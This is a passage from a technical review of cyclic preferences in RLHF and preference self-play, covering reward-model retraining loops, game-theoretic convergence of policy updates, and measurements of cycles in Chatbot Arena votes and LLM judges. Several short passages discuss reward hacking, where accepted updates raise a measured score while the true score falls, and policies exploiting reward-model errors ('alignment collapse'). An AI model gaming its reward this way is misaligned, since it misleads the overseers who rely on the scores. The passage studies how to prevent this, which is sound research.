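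The optimizer may add to the effect. The exact solution can raise a response's probability from one in 60 million to nearly 1 in a single round. But PPO learns only from responses that the policy samples, so even a correct reward for a rare response would change the policy slowly.

Premature convergence to an arbitrary option fits this explanation, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. Swamy and colleagues trained their reward models on stored responses from earlier in the run, which would still include pairs of different options if they went back far enough. Adding a small, fixed share of uniformly sampled options to the comparisons would test the explanation directly. If the policy stopped because it lacked informative pairs, it should then start to rotate.

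### Policies that influence their next reward model

All these loops treat the current reward as fixed during optimization, although the policy's responses help determine the next one. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, model retraining as a Stackelberg game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by refitting to the policy's data. A change in the policy then affects its reward both directly and through the refitted reward model. The paper calculates this indirect effect, which standard training ignores.

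Including both effects is equivalent to maximizing a corrected reward,

r(y) + ⟨g, I(y)⟩.

Here I(y) is how the reward model's parameters would change if response y had slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction of parameter change that most increases the policy's average reward. The correction is positive if giving y more weight would raise that average and negative if it would lower it.

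Gauthier and colleagues simplify this to the effect of a response on its own reward. If the reward model overrates y, labels on y will pull its reward down, so the correction is negative. The corrected objective discourages overrated responses in advance, whereas standard training produces them as long as they score well. Gauthier and colleagues call it "alignment collapse" when a policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the policy's responses reinforces those errors instead of removing them.

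In their experiments with small networks, where the true utility is known, this was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent that utility, and a larger reward model could help considerably. Extra capacity cannot remove the misfit caused by a cycle, however. The pairwise version of the theory allows any preference probabilities, including cyclic ones, but none of the experiments was designed to test cycles, so it is unknown whether the correction would stop a policy from rotating.

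Another experiment used 500 rounds of training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. In each round the model wrote eight candidate responses, and training moved it toward the one with the highest score. Another language model then judged the final models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. Ignoring ties, the model trained with the correction beat the standard one 63% of the time when the correction used the true preferences of the simulated labeler, and 55% of the time when the correction estimated the reward model's errors from how its predictions changed between updates.

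Only the second version could be used in practice, and its advantage is small. The first version chooses among candidates using information that the standard loop lacks, so its larger gain may come as much from that information as from foresight. The researchers also deliberately kept the reward model weak by training only its final layer.

### Acceptance rules that cycle forever

Some systems improve without any retraining. A language model proposes a revision of an answer or a prompt, and an acceptance rule decides whether the revision replaces the current version. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, prove that such a system can cycle forever if the rule only compares the two versions with each other. Their example has three versions of a prompt or answer, scored in three categories:

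| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Version 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Version 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the rule accepts a revision that scores higher in most categories, version 2 replaces version 1, version 3 replaces version 2, and version 1 replaces version 3. This is Condorcet's example with categories in place of voters. The cycle involves no measurement error, and it also happens when the judge is a language model whose preferences cycle.

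The proposals in the proof follow the order of the cycle, but they don't have to. When version 1 is current, the rule accepts version 2 and rejects version 3, so a system that keeps proposing both alternatives to the current version will cycle indefinitely. It stops only if someone proposes a version that beats all the others.

With a noisy judge, the path becomes irregular but doesn't end. Suppose that in the running example one randomly chosen person decides each proposal, and the system proposes the two alternatives equally often. The current version then follows the random walk mentioned earlier for scoring responses. It keeps moving among all three responses and is most often A.

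Hamm and Zhang also prove that a rule based on a single score avoids cycling. The rule accepts a revision only if the average score rises by more than the possible estimation error. Every accepted revision is therefore a real improvement in that average, and the system can never return to a version it has replaced. In the example, all three versions average 0.6, so the rule accepts none of the revisions.

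The average can rise while performance in some categories falls. When Hamm and Zhang had a language model edit prompts for a set of reasoning tasks, rules without a fixed standard for each category allowed a category to get worse at some point in 13 of 30 runs, even as the average rose. This happened in none of 30 runs when the rule also compared each category with its starting level or its best level so far.

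The guarantee also requires the margin to exceed the measurement error on data that the proposing model has not seen. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that accepted updates can raise a measured score in every round while the true score falls. Using a single score can therefore stop the cycling but still allow reward hacking.

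## Self-play on the preferences themselves

Self-play methods drop the reward model and train directly on the preferences. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge compares them in pairs, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. With enough samples, that share approaches P(y ≻ π_t), the response's win rate against the current policy. The judge can be a person, another language model, or a general preference model, which scores pairs of responses directly and can therefore represent cycles.

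The standard update is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)),

where η is the step size. Responses that win more often than average gain probability, and the others lose it. In the running example, one step from the uniform policy at η = 1 gives A 35.6% of the time and B and C 32.2% each. This is the retraining loop of Chen and colleagues with a fully refreshed reference and all samples drawn from the current policy, a setting in which the symmetric cycle never settles.

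### Why the policy orbits

When the steps are very small, the update becomes a continuous motion,

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) [P(y ≻ π) − 1/2].

Suppose the minimax winner π* is interior, meaning that it gives every response some probability. The divergence KL(π* ‖ π) then never changes:

1. In the sum that defines the divergence, only log π(y) changes over time, at the rate P(y ≻ π) − 1/2. The divergence therefore changes at the rate −Σ π*(y)[P(y ≻ π) − 1/2] = 1/2 − P(π* ≻ π).
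2. Every response ties with an interior minimax winner, so every policy does too, and P(π* ≻ π) = 1/2.
3. The rate of change is therefore zero.

With three responses, the policies at a given divergence from π* form a closed loop around it, and the policy moves around that loop forever. With more responses, the path can be more complicated, but Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that almost every path still returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Their result covers a family of learning rules, so switching to another rule in the family does not stop the cycling.

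If π* gives some responses zero probability, P(π* ≻ π) can exceed one half, and the divergence then falls. When there is a Condorcet winner, for example, it falls to zero.

### Why finite steps spiral outward

Real training takes finite steps. Write a_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 for a response's advantage. The update is then

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η a_t(y) − log Z_t, where Z_t = Σ π_t(y) exp(η a_t(y)).

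π* ties with every policy, so averaging over π* removes the middle term, and one step raises KL(π* ‖ π) by exactly log Z_t. Because the advantages average to zero under π_t and the exponential is convex, Z_t is above 1 unless every response has the same win rate. Each step therefore moves the policy further from the minimax winner, by about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates.

In the symmetric cycle with a = 0.2 and step size η = 1, a small deviation from the uniform policy takes about 55 steps to circle it once and grows by 44% in that time. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but don't reverse it. At η = 0.1, one circuit takes about 544 steps and the deviation grows by less than 4%.

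*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) gives the same explanation, that discrete updates only approximate the continuous motion and so break its conservation law. Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that the policy ends up near the boundary, where at least one response has almost disappeared. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) calls this result discouraging because it holds even when the minimax winner is interior. Updating on sampled actions doesn't help either. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that if two players update this way and the equilibrium is interior, then once their strategies leave a closed region away from the boundary, the expected time until they return is infinite.

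### Why the average iterate still converges

The same equation shows that the average policy over training does well. Add it up over T rounds for any fixed response y. The left side ends at log π_{T+1}(y), which cannot be above zero, and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, limits each log Z_t to η²/8. Dividing by ηT gives

P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ log(1/π₁(y))/(ηT) + η/8,

where π̄ is the average iterate, the mixture of all policies seen during training. The left side is correct because a response's win rate against a mixture is the average of its win rates against the policies in it.

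With the best step size, the bound becomes √(log(1/π₁(y))/(2T)). Starting from a uniform policy over three responses, about 5,500 rounds guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.01. With a million responses, the same guarantee takes about 69,000 rounds. The bound is weaker for language models, which give most long responses tiny probabilities. If log(1/π₁(y)) is 200 for some response y, the same guarantee against y takes a million rounds.

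Swamy and colleagues prove a more general version for any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average reward eventually matches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. They also show that one policy is enough, where earlier methods trained two against each other. If two copies start out equal and use the same algorithm, the symmetry of the game gives them the same losses in each round, so they stay equal. A single policy playing against itself therefore has the same guarantee as two players. If one response beats all others by a clear margin, the average converges faster, at about 1/T instead of 1/√T.

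They tested this in the three-option experiment where the policy trained on a reward model had settled on one option. The average self-play policy came close to the exact minimax winner for every mix of the three populations.

They also trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. They divided the surface into 45-degree slices around the starting point. A run lost to any run that ended in the next slice around, and within a slice, the run that ended further out won. By symmetry, the minimax winner should choose all directions equally often and stay away from the center. During training, the ant's end position moved in full circles with an average radius of about 10. Its behavior averaged over training resembled the minimax winner, but its preferred direction kept changing.

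### A checkpoint is not an average

Developers usually deploy the last checkpoint of a training run. To deploy the average iterate exactly, they would have to store every checkpoint and pick one at random for each response. Averaging the checkpoints' parameters takes less storage, but a neural network's output probabilities are not linear in its parameters, so the result is a different policy.

Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm instead returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data. When preferences cycle, the best checkpoint depends on the validation opponent, and the theorem about the average does not cover individual checkpoints.

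Munos and colleagues tried parameter averaging on a summarization model, using a moving average of past parameters as the opponent and a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The averaged model beat the last checkpoint 66% of the time in one run, but only 48% in another that used a faster-moving average. Averaging can also smooth out ordinary training noise, so the gain in the first run is not evidence of an orbit.

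### A penalty toward a fixed reference

Adding a KL penalty to both players turns the orbit into an inward spiral, although its center is then the regularized equilibrium, not the minimax winner. Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, first mixes the current policy with the reference and then improves on the mixture:

π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π̃_t)).

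If π*_τ is the regularized equilibrium, each step satisfies

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The penalty shrinks the distance by a fraction ητ at each step, but outward drift from the finite step size can add up to 2η². With a constant step size, the distance can remain as large as about 2η/τ, so the convergence proof uses steps that shrink over time.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces INPO, which measures win rates against the current policy π_t instead of the mixture π̃_t. This makes sampling easier, because a language model cannot sample exactly from π̃_t. Moving directly to the best response would be unstable, so each update also stays close to π_t.

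INPO avoids estimating win rates by training on single labels. It samples two responses from the current policy and has the judge choose the better one. The training target is an increase of η/2 in the winner's log probability relative to the loser's, after accounting for the pull toward the reference. A single label makes this target noisy, but with unlimited data, the policy that minimizes the squared error is exactly the one the update defines.

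*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapts INPO to image generators but replaces the squared error with a logistic loss, so the exact minimizer no longer matches the original update.

In the symmetric cycle with a = 0.2 and τ = 0.01, an INPO policy near the equilibrium returns to it only if the step size η is below about 1.5.

### Using the next policy's win rates

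The outward drift arises because the update uses win rates against the old policy. Suppose it used win rates against the new one:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+1})).

For an interior minimax winner, the earlier calculation then gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t),

so every step moves inward. The difficulty is that π_{t+1} appears on both sides.

The equation describes the regularized equilibrium with π_t as the reference and τ = 1/η, so one solution is to train to that equilibrium in an inner loop, make it the new reference and repeat. In the running example with τ = 0.1 and a uniform start, the divergence from the minimax winner falls from 0.087 to 0.038 after one round and to 0.019 after two. The reference has to stay fixed until the policy settles, because replacing it after every step brings back the plain multiplicative-weights update. DeepNash, a program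 that plays the board game Stratego, uses an approximate version that resets the reference at regular intervals.

Extragradient methods approximate the new policy with less computation. They take a trial step, measure win rates against the trial policy, and use those win rates to take the real step from the original policy. In the symmetric cycle with a = 0.2 and η = 1, this shrinks a small deviation by about 0.66% per step, whereas the plain update makes it grow by about 0.66%. Optimistic methods skip the trial step and extrapolate from the last two rounds, replacing P(y ≻ π_t) with 2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1}). Both approaches are meant to find the minimax winner of the original game, without a penalty.

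*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) modifies an optimistic step by adding a small pull toward the running average of past policies. The pull disappears when the policy matches this average, so any interior policy where the method stops is an equilibrium of the original game. Savcı proves convergence only from starting points near an equilibrium. If the pull is too strong, the policy and its average can match too early and stall at an exploitability of around 0.1.

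In Savcı's game-playing experiments with neural networks, problems arose when the reference lagged too far behind the policy. At common settings with the same average lag, 10 of 40 runs collapsed when the reference was reset periodically, and none did when it was a running average. The two methods performed equally well once tuned.

### Turning the average into the last iterate

In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) run an ordinary learning algorithm in the background. It produces a policy x_t in each round, but the policy that competes is x̄_t, the average of all the policies produced so far.

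The background algorithm needs the win rates against x_t, which never competes on its own. Because win rates against a mixture are averages, it can recover them by subtraction:

u_t = t ū_t − (t − 1) ū_{t−1},

where ū_t are the win rates against x̄_t. For example, suppose the first proposal is always A and the second is always C. B wins 20% of the time against A and 45% against the equal mix of A and C, so its win rate against C must be 2 × 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.7. The background algorithm receives exactly what it would have seen in ordinary self-play, so its proposals are the same, and the last policy to compete is their average.

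But for a language model, this brings back the original problem, because the method must compute a running average of policies. The subtraction also multiplies errors in the measured win rates by about t.

### Rates and assumptions

The table compares the guarantees for the last iterate after T rounds with n responses. The "gap" is the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability. Cai and colleagues review the results for extragradient and optimistic methods.

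| Method | What the last iterate approaches | Proven rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Regularized equilibrium | KL at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) | Exact win rates, shrinking steps |
| INPO | Regularized equilibrium | KL at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), where C = max(Bτ, 1) | Exact updates, shrinking steps, log probability ratios to the reference never above B in size |
| Extragradient and optimistic gradient | Original equilibrium | Gap of order 1/√T, or 1/T for accelerated versions whose constant grows polynomially with n | Exact win rates |
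| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original equilibrium | Exponentially fast if the equilibrium is unique, but arbitrarily slow in the worst case | Exact win rates |
| GARIP | Original equilibrium | No general rate | Interior equilibrium, small steps, nearby start |
| Average-to-last reduction | Original equilibrium | Gap of order (log n)/T | Exact win rates and running average |

At τ = 0.1, the Nash-MD bound takes 80,000 updates to fall below 0.01, and halving τ quadruples that number. The reduction guarantees exploitability of at most 0.01 after about 220 rounds in a three-response game if the background algorithm is optimistic multiplicative weights with its largest permitted step.

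A penalized method can also approach the original equilibrium if τ is small enough. Cai and colleagues report a rate of about (log T)/T when τ is set in advance for a run of known length, but this guarantee covers only the final step. Lowering τ gradually gives a guarantee at every step, but at a slower rate of about T^(−1/4).

In practice, training estimates win rates from sampled comparisons. If each player sees only its own result, the average iterate can converge at a rate of 1/√T, but the last iterate can converge no faster than T^(−1/3) in expectation and T^(−1/4) with high probability. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) shows that the last iterate can also converge at 1/√T if each player sees the other's action.

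*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) points out that preference training meets that condition, because the developer has both responses in every comparison. The paper's algorithm achieves the best possible dependence on both T and the number of actions, up to logarithmic factors.

These guarantees all assume a tabular policy, in which every response has its own adjustable probability. A language model has too many possible responses for that, and changing its parameters to favor one response changes the probabilities of others. The theorems give reason to expect a method to converge, but no usable estimate of how long a language model would take.

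### A preference model with a cyclic part

Self-play can respond to a cycle only if the judge represents it. The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, gives each response a scalar reward r(y) and a vector v(y), and models the log odds that people prefer y to y′ as

r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′).

The matrix W is skew-symmetric, so swapping the responses flips the sign of the last term. For two-dimensional unit vectors, this term is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three vectors 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle in which each response beats the next by the same amount. The earlier split of the running example's log odds into rewards and a cyclic residual has this form, so the model can reproduce the example exactly.

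An earlier general preference model has only the vector term. In two dimensions, it cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. A response beats all the others only if their vectors lie within the half-turn on one side of its own, but the vectors in a cycle must go all the way around the origin. The hybrid model can represent this case by giving that response a high reward.

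To test this, the researchers built preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores four responses per prompt on several qualities. They chose three responses that formed a cycle, each beating the next on a different quality, then added a fourth that beat all three. A scalar reward can correctly order at most five of the six pairs for each prompt.

The models learned in two stages. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as they identified the best response, which is enough to predict three pairs but leaves the other three to chance. It then rose toward 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage sooner and reached a higher final accuracy than a four-dimensional vector-only model, while the two-dimensional vector-only model failed to learn the cycle. The test shows that the hybrid model can learn a cycle deliberately built into the data.

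The two parts separate less cleanly in models trained on ordinary preference data. The vector term is purely cyclic only if its vectors average to zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the vector term probably also captured some of the overall ranking.

The same paper adds a self-play method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization, that changes the judge during training. In round t it multiplies the reward part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t, so a positive λ makes the policy learn the overall ranking first. If every update is exact, the average policy's duality gap falls at a rate of 1/√T. The last iterate has no such guarantee, because the underlying update is still multiplicative weights.

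The language-model runs lasted three rounds with λ = 1. The weight of the cyclic part was therefore 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, so the policy never trained on the full preferences that the theorem concerns. With one preference model, the policy trained on this schedule scored 41.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.6% for constant weights. The extra weight on the ranking could explain the gain.

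### Has a language model been seen to cycle?

Munos and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* do not report a language model cycling during training, but their experiments were not designed to detect cycling. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for only three rounds. It scored well on benchmarks, but their convergence bound after three rounds would be at least 800 nats at, for example, τ = 0.1, which is too loose to show that the policy was near equilibrium.

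The most relevant data come from Munos and colleagues, who compared 14 summarization models with one another, including the starting model. The Nash-MD model closest to pure self-play beat all the others, so it was the Condorcet winner. Three lower-ranked models formed a cycle, but the margins were so small that they could easily be sampling noise. The standard RLHF model beat the self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model beat one of the averaged models 51.2% of the time, and that averaged model beat the RLHF model 51.0% of the time.

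To detect an orbit, researchers would need a longer run in which they compare each checkpoint with many earlier ones. Comparing it only with its predecessor could miss the orbit, since each checkpoint could beat the one before it, as in the three-round loop. A benchmark with a fixed opponent could also miss it, because a policy can change direction without its average score changing much.

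## How cyclic real preference data are

The harm a cycle can do depends on its strength. In a cycle of three responses where each beats the next only 52% of the time, a policy that always gives one of them has an exploitability of 0.02. So we need to know how often real preferences cycle and by what margins. Both are hard to measure, because a few noisy labels can form a cycle by chance.

### Majority cycles, cycle sums and noise

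Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, and developers collect one label for each pair. The three labels can form a cycle in either direction. The table shows how often they do in three populations that differ only in how often people prefer A to C. The cycle sum adds the log odds around the loop and is zero if Bradley–Terry holds.

| Population | A over C | Cycle sum | Labels say A over B, B over C, C over A | Labels say the reverse |
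|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry holds | 69% | 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Nonzero cycle sum, no majority cycle | 60% | 0.41 | 14.4% | 9.6% |
| Majority cycle | 40% | 1.22 | 21.6% | 6.4% |

The labels form a cycle about 22%, 24% and 28% of the time in the three populations, so the overall rate barely separates them. In the first, a scalar reward fits the preference percentages, and every cycle is noise. In the second, a scalar reward cannot match the percentages, but A still beats both other responses. The third is the only one in which every response loses to another.

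The direction of the cycles is more informative, because noise around a Bradley–Terry reward produces cycles equally often in both directions. The ratio between the last two columns is the exponential of the cycle sum, so it is 1 in the first population, 1.5 in the second and 3.4 in the third.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing tested for a nonzero cycle sum in human votes from Chatbot Arena, starting with 57,477 votes on pairs of answers from 64 language models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest group of models that the remaining pairs connected. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes. Connecting 32 models takes 31 pairs, so the other 43 each close an independent loop.

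The test measures the share of the squared log odds, weighted by the number of votes, that lies in the cyclic residual. This share was 4.2%. To estimate the share that noise alone would produce, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate 2,000 datasets with the same number of votes per pair. The average share in these datasets was 2.5%, and 0.8% of them had a share of at least 4.2% (p = 0.008).

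On this test, the misfit is real but small. The best scalar reward loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, and most of that is noise. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures the total misfit, was 70.6, and noise alone would give about 43. Dividing the excess of 27.6 by twice the number of votes gives 0.0009 nats, or about 0.0013 bits, per comparison. In a symmetric three-way cycle with that misfit, each response would beat the next about 52% of the time. The misfit in the running example is roughly 90 times larger. The Arena figure is an average, though, so a few pairs could have much larger errors.

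The result depends somewhat on how Xing handled the data. It held when the minimum was 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened it to p = 0.06, and it lost significance altogether when Xing also included sparsely compared pairs. The cyclic share was highest on coding prompts, at 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise, but with so few votes this difference was not significant (p = 0.088). On mathematical prompts, the share was no higher than expected from noise.

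Xing says the result rejects every scalar score for these votes, but the simulation compares the votes only with the logistic formula. A scalar score with a different curve can also produce nonzero cycle sums, and so can preferences with a clear majority ranking. The test therefore does not show that any three of the models form a majority cycle.

### Cycles among models and cycles among responses

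The items in Xing's test are models, whereas a reward model scores responses to a particular prompt. Each Arena win rate averages over many prompts and voters, and averaging over prompts can create a cycle by itself. If three kinds of prompt produce the three rankings held by Condorcet's voters, the pooled votes cycle even though the votes on each prompt do not.

*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) used quality scores that ten AI judges had given to answers from 63 systems. It sorted the systems into groups of seven with similar ability. For each judge, it then took five questions at a time and counted which system of each pair won on more of them. Of the 3,600 resulting tables, 1,249 (34.7%) contained a majority cycle. A cycle was impossible on any single question, because the judge had given each answer one number.

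A reward model can handle a cycle of this kind because it can rank the systems differently on each question. A cycle that comes from pooling voters can be a problem, because the model's input usually doesn't identify the voter, so it has to give each response one score for everyone. The Arena votes are pooled across both questions and voters.

Pooling can also hide cycles. If responses cycle in one direction on half the prompts and in the other direction on the rest, the model-level win rates can be even. The small misfit on Chatbot Arena therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how cyclic people's preferences are for a single prompt.

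Win rates are also harder to compare if different pairs of models meet on different prompts, since each win rate then averages over a different mixture of prompts. Alqithami (2026) points out in *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* that dropping ties can have the same effect. If two models often tie on easy prompts, their remaining votes come mostly from hard ones.

### AI judges on a single prompt

AI judges are easier to study at the level of responses, because researchers can ask them about every pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took four sets of three models and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the answers within each set to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions for two of the sets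 and on 8.5% for a set of three models of similar ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21–23% of instructions in every set.

Most of these cases are near-ties. The researchers treated any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and counted a triple as non-transitive if, for example, A tied with B, B tied with C, but A beat C. A judge that follows Bradley–Terry exactly can produce this pattern, since preferences of 52% for A over B and for B over C imply 54% for A over C. Without the tie band, the rates fall to 0.25–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

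Position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second, is involved in most of the remainder. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer, regardless of content, produces a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. If it sees A before C instead, the same judge produces a consistent ranking.

When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three models of similar ability without the tie band, it produced 23 cycles. In 22 of them, at least one of the three verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. The remaining cycle was the only one among the 217 instructions on which all three verdicts stayed the same. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause of cycles and suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, but one case is weak evidence. The count rose to 10 in 181 when the judge reasoned step by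 step, used a checklist and could declare ties, though some of these may involve ties and so not be strict cycles.

Averaged over all the instructions, the preferences among 20 models contained no majority cycle. One appeared when each comparison used a single call with the order chosen at random: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. Even with balanced orders, the cycle sums were not all zero. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but the observed rate was 72%.

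Tests on newer judges give similar results. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 to compare summaries of 200 news articles. Four models wrote the summaries, all to the same length limit. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the preferences, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges mostly favored the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the start of the prompt to the end could reverse the bias.

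Zarei and colleagues then looked for cycles only in triples where all three preferences stayed the same after positions were swapped. At most 1.7% of these triples were cyclic, and four of the eight combinations of judge and layout had no cycles. But position bias eliminated most of the data, leaving as few as 117 of 800 triples in one combination. Finding no cycles in 117 triples is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. The filter probably also removes many weak cycles, because position easily sways a judge with only a slight preference.

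In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight systems' summaries of each of 30 documents, three times per pair. When they judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, compared with 25% for a judge that flips coins. Across all four criteria, however, between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one cycle. Both results are possible because eight summaries form 56 triples, so one cycle makes only 1.8% of a document's triples cyclic. A document with a cycle may still have a summary that beats all the others.

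Gupta and Kumar interpret the cycles as sparse noise, because removing them all with as few reversed comparisons as possible produced rankings that agreed no better with human ratings overall. But removing genuine cycles might not improve agreement either, so this result doesn't settle whether the cycles are noise. Position bias could also have contributed to the cycles, because with three calls per pair, the two presentation orders cannot appear equally often.

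The highest rates of strict cycles, with near-ties left out, come from *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers. It reports cycles in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude some triples in which one answer beats both others, since those cannot form a cycle. With these triples excluded, a judge choosing at random would produce cycles in at least a third of the remaining triples, instead of a quarter.

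Cycles are more common among answers of similar quality, both in the results of Xu and colleagues and in the earlier work that *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews. The same review finds that weaker judges are less transitive. The judges in these studies are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current judges may cycle less. But a well-trained policy produces many responses of similar quality, so cycles may be more common among them than in these averages. Preferences between such responses tend to be weak, though, which limits how much a policy loses by picking the wrong one.

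### How noisy people's choices are

None of these studies measures how often people's preferences among responses to the same prompt are cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues' reanalysis mostly concerned choices between options such as gambles, and the cyclic HelpSteer matrices came from attributes that Chen and colleagues assigned at random.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence of how noisy people's labels are. Ten people repeated earlier comparisons after three days, without seeing their first answers, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Each person compared the same responses both times, so disagreement between annotators cannot explain the changes.

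If we ignore ties and assume that the two choices were independent, we would expect an agreement rate of 68% from a person who picks their usual favorite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If such a person had a fixed ranking of three responses and labeled each pair once, the labels would form a cycle in 16% of triples, although the ranking contains none. That is higher than any of the rates above for strict cycles in AI judges. Collecting one human label per pair would therefore make preferences look quite cyclic even if everyone had the same consistent ranking.

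### Cycles built from UltraFeedback

Researchers who want to test whether a model can learn cycles often construct them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* to test the general preference model with only a vector term, described in the previous section. As in the test of the hybrid model, they used UltraFeedback's ratings, here for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They chose three responses to the same prompt so that the first beat the second on one criterion, the second beat the third on another, and the third beat the first on yet another. For each pair, they labeled the response with the higher rating on that pair's criterion as preferred.

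This produced four datasets with between 216 and 363 instances each. The general preference model reached 100% accuracy on all four, while Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar reward can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so its best possible score is about 67%. Three of the four reward models came close to that limit, although the paper compares the Bradley–Terry result to random guessing.

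The experiment shows that the general preference model can learn cycles from data. The perfect score is weaker evidence that the model generalizes, because the researchers trained for 50 epochs and tested on other pairs from the same dataset. Every triple in that dataset is a cycle, so a model that has learned two comparisons in a triple could infer the third.

The researchers chose which criterion would decide each pair of responses and kept the triples where that choice produced a cycle. Nobody compared these responses and preferred them in a cycle, so the accuracy also isn't evidence of how common cycles are in natural data.

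The paper also argues that cycles occur in UltraFeedback even when the criterion stays the same, and gives two examples. In the first, about an arts center in Mississippi, it suggests that some evaluators might prefer response A to B, others B to C, and others C to A, but it reports no votes. The ratings it lists favor C, which has the highest total, beats B on three of the four criteria, and beats A on two of the three criteria where A and C differ.

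On RewardBench, which tests separate pairs of responses, the general preference model scored 91.9% and the Bradley–Terry model 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter base model. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, the scores were 82.3% and 74.9%. These gains are not evidence of cycles, because a scalar reward could in principle order all the separate pairs correctly. They more likely come from other differences between the models, such as the general preference model's extra dimensions and prompt-dependent scaling.

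### What developers need to collect

Developers need labels for all three pairs in a triple of responses to find out whether preferences on a prompt cycle. If people prefer A to B and B to C, but nobody has compared A with C, the preferences could form either a ranking or a cycle. Alqithami notes that filling in the missing comparison as 50% does not help distinguish the two. A dataset with two responses per prompt contains no triples, however large it is.

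They also need repeated labels for each pair. The table shows about how many labels per pair it takes for the expected result to be two standard errors from the chance result.

| True preferences | To detect a nonzero cycle sum | To establish every majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each response beats the next 60% of the time | 35 | 100 |
| Each response beats the next 52% of the time | 830 | 2,500 |
| A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time | 300 | 100 |

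In the last row, 100 labels per pair would be enough to show the ranking but probably not to show that Bradley–Terry fails. A study that searches many triples for cycles needs more labels than this, because some triples will look cyclic by chance.

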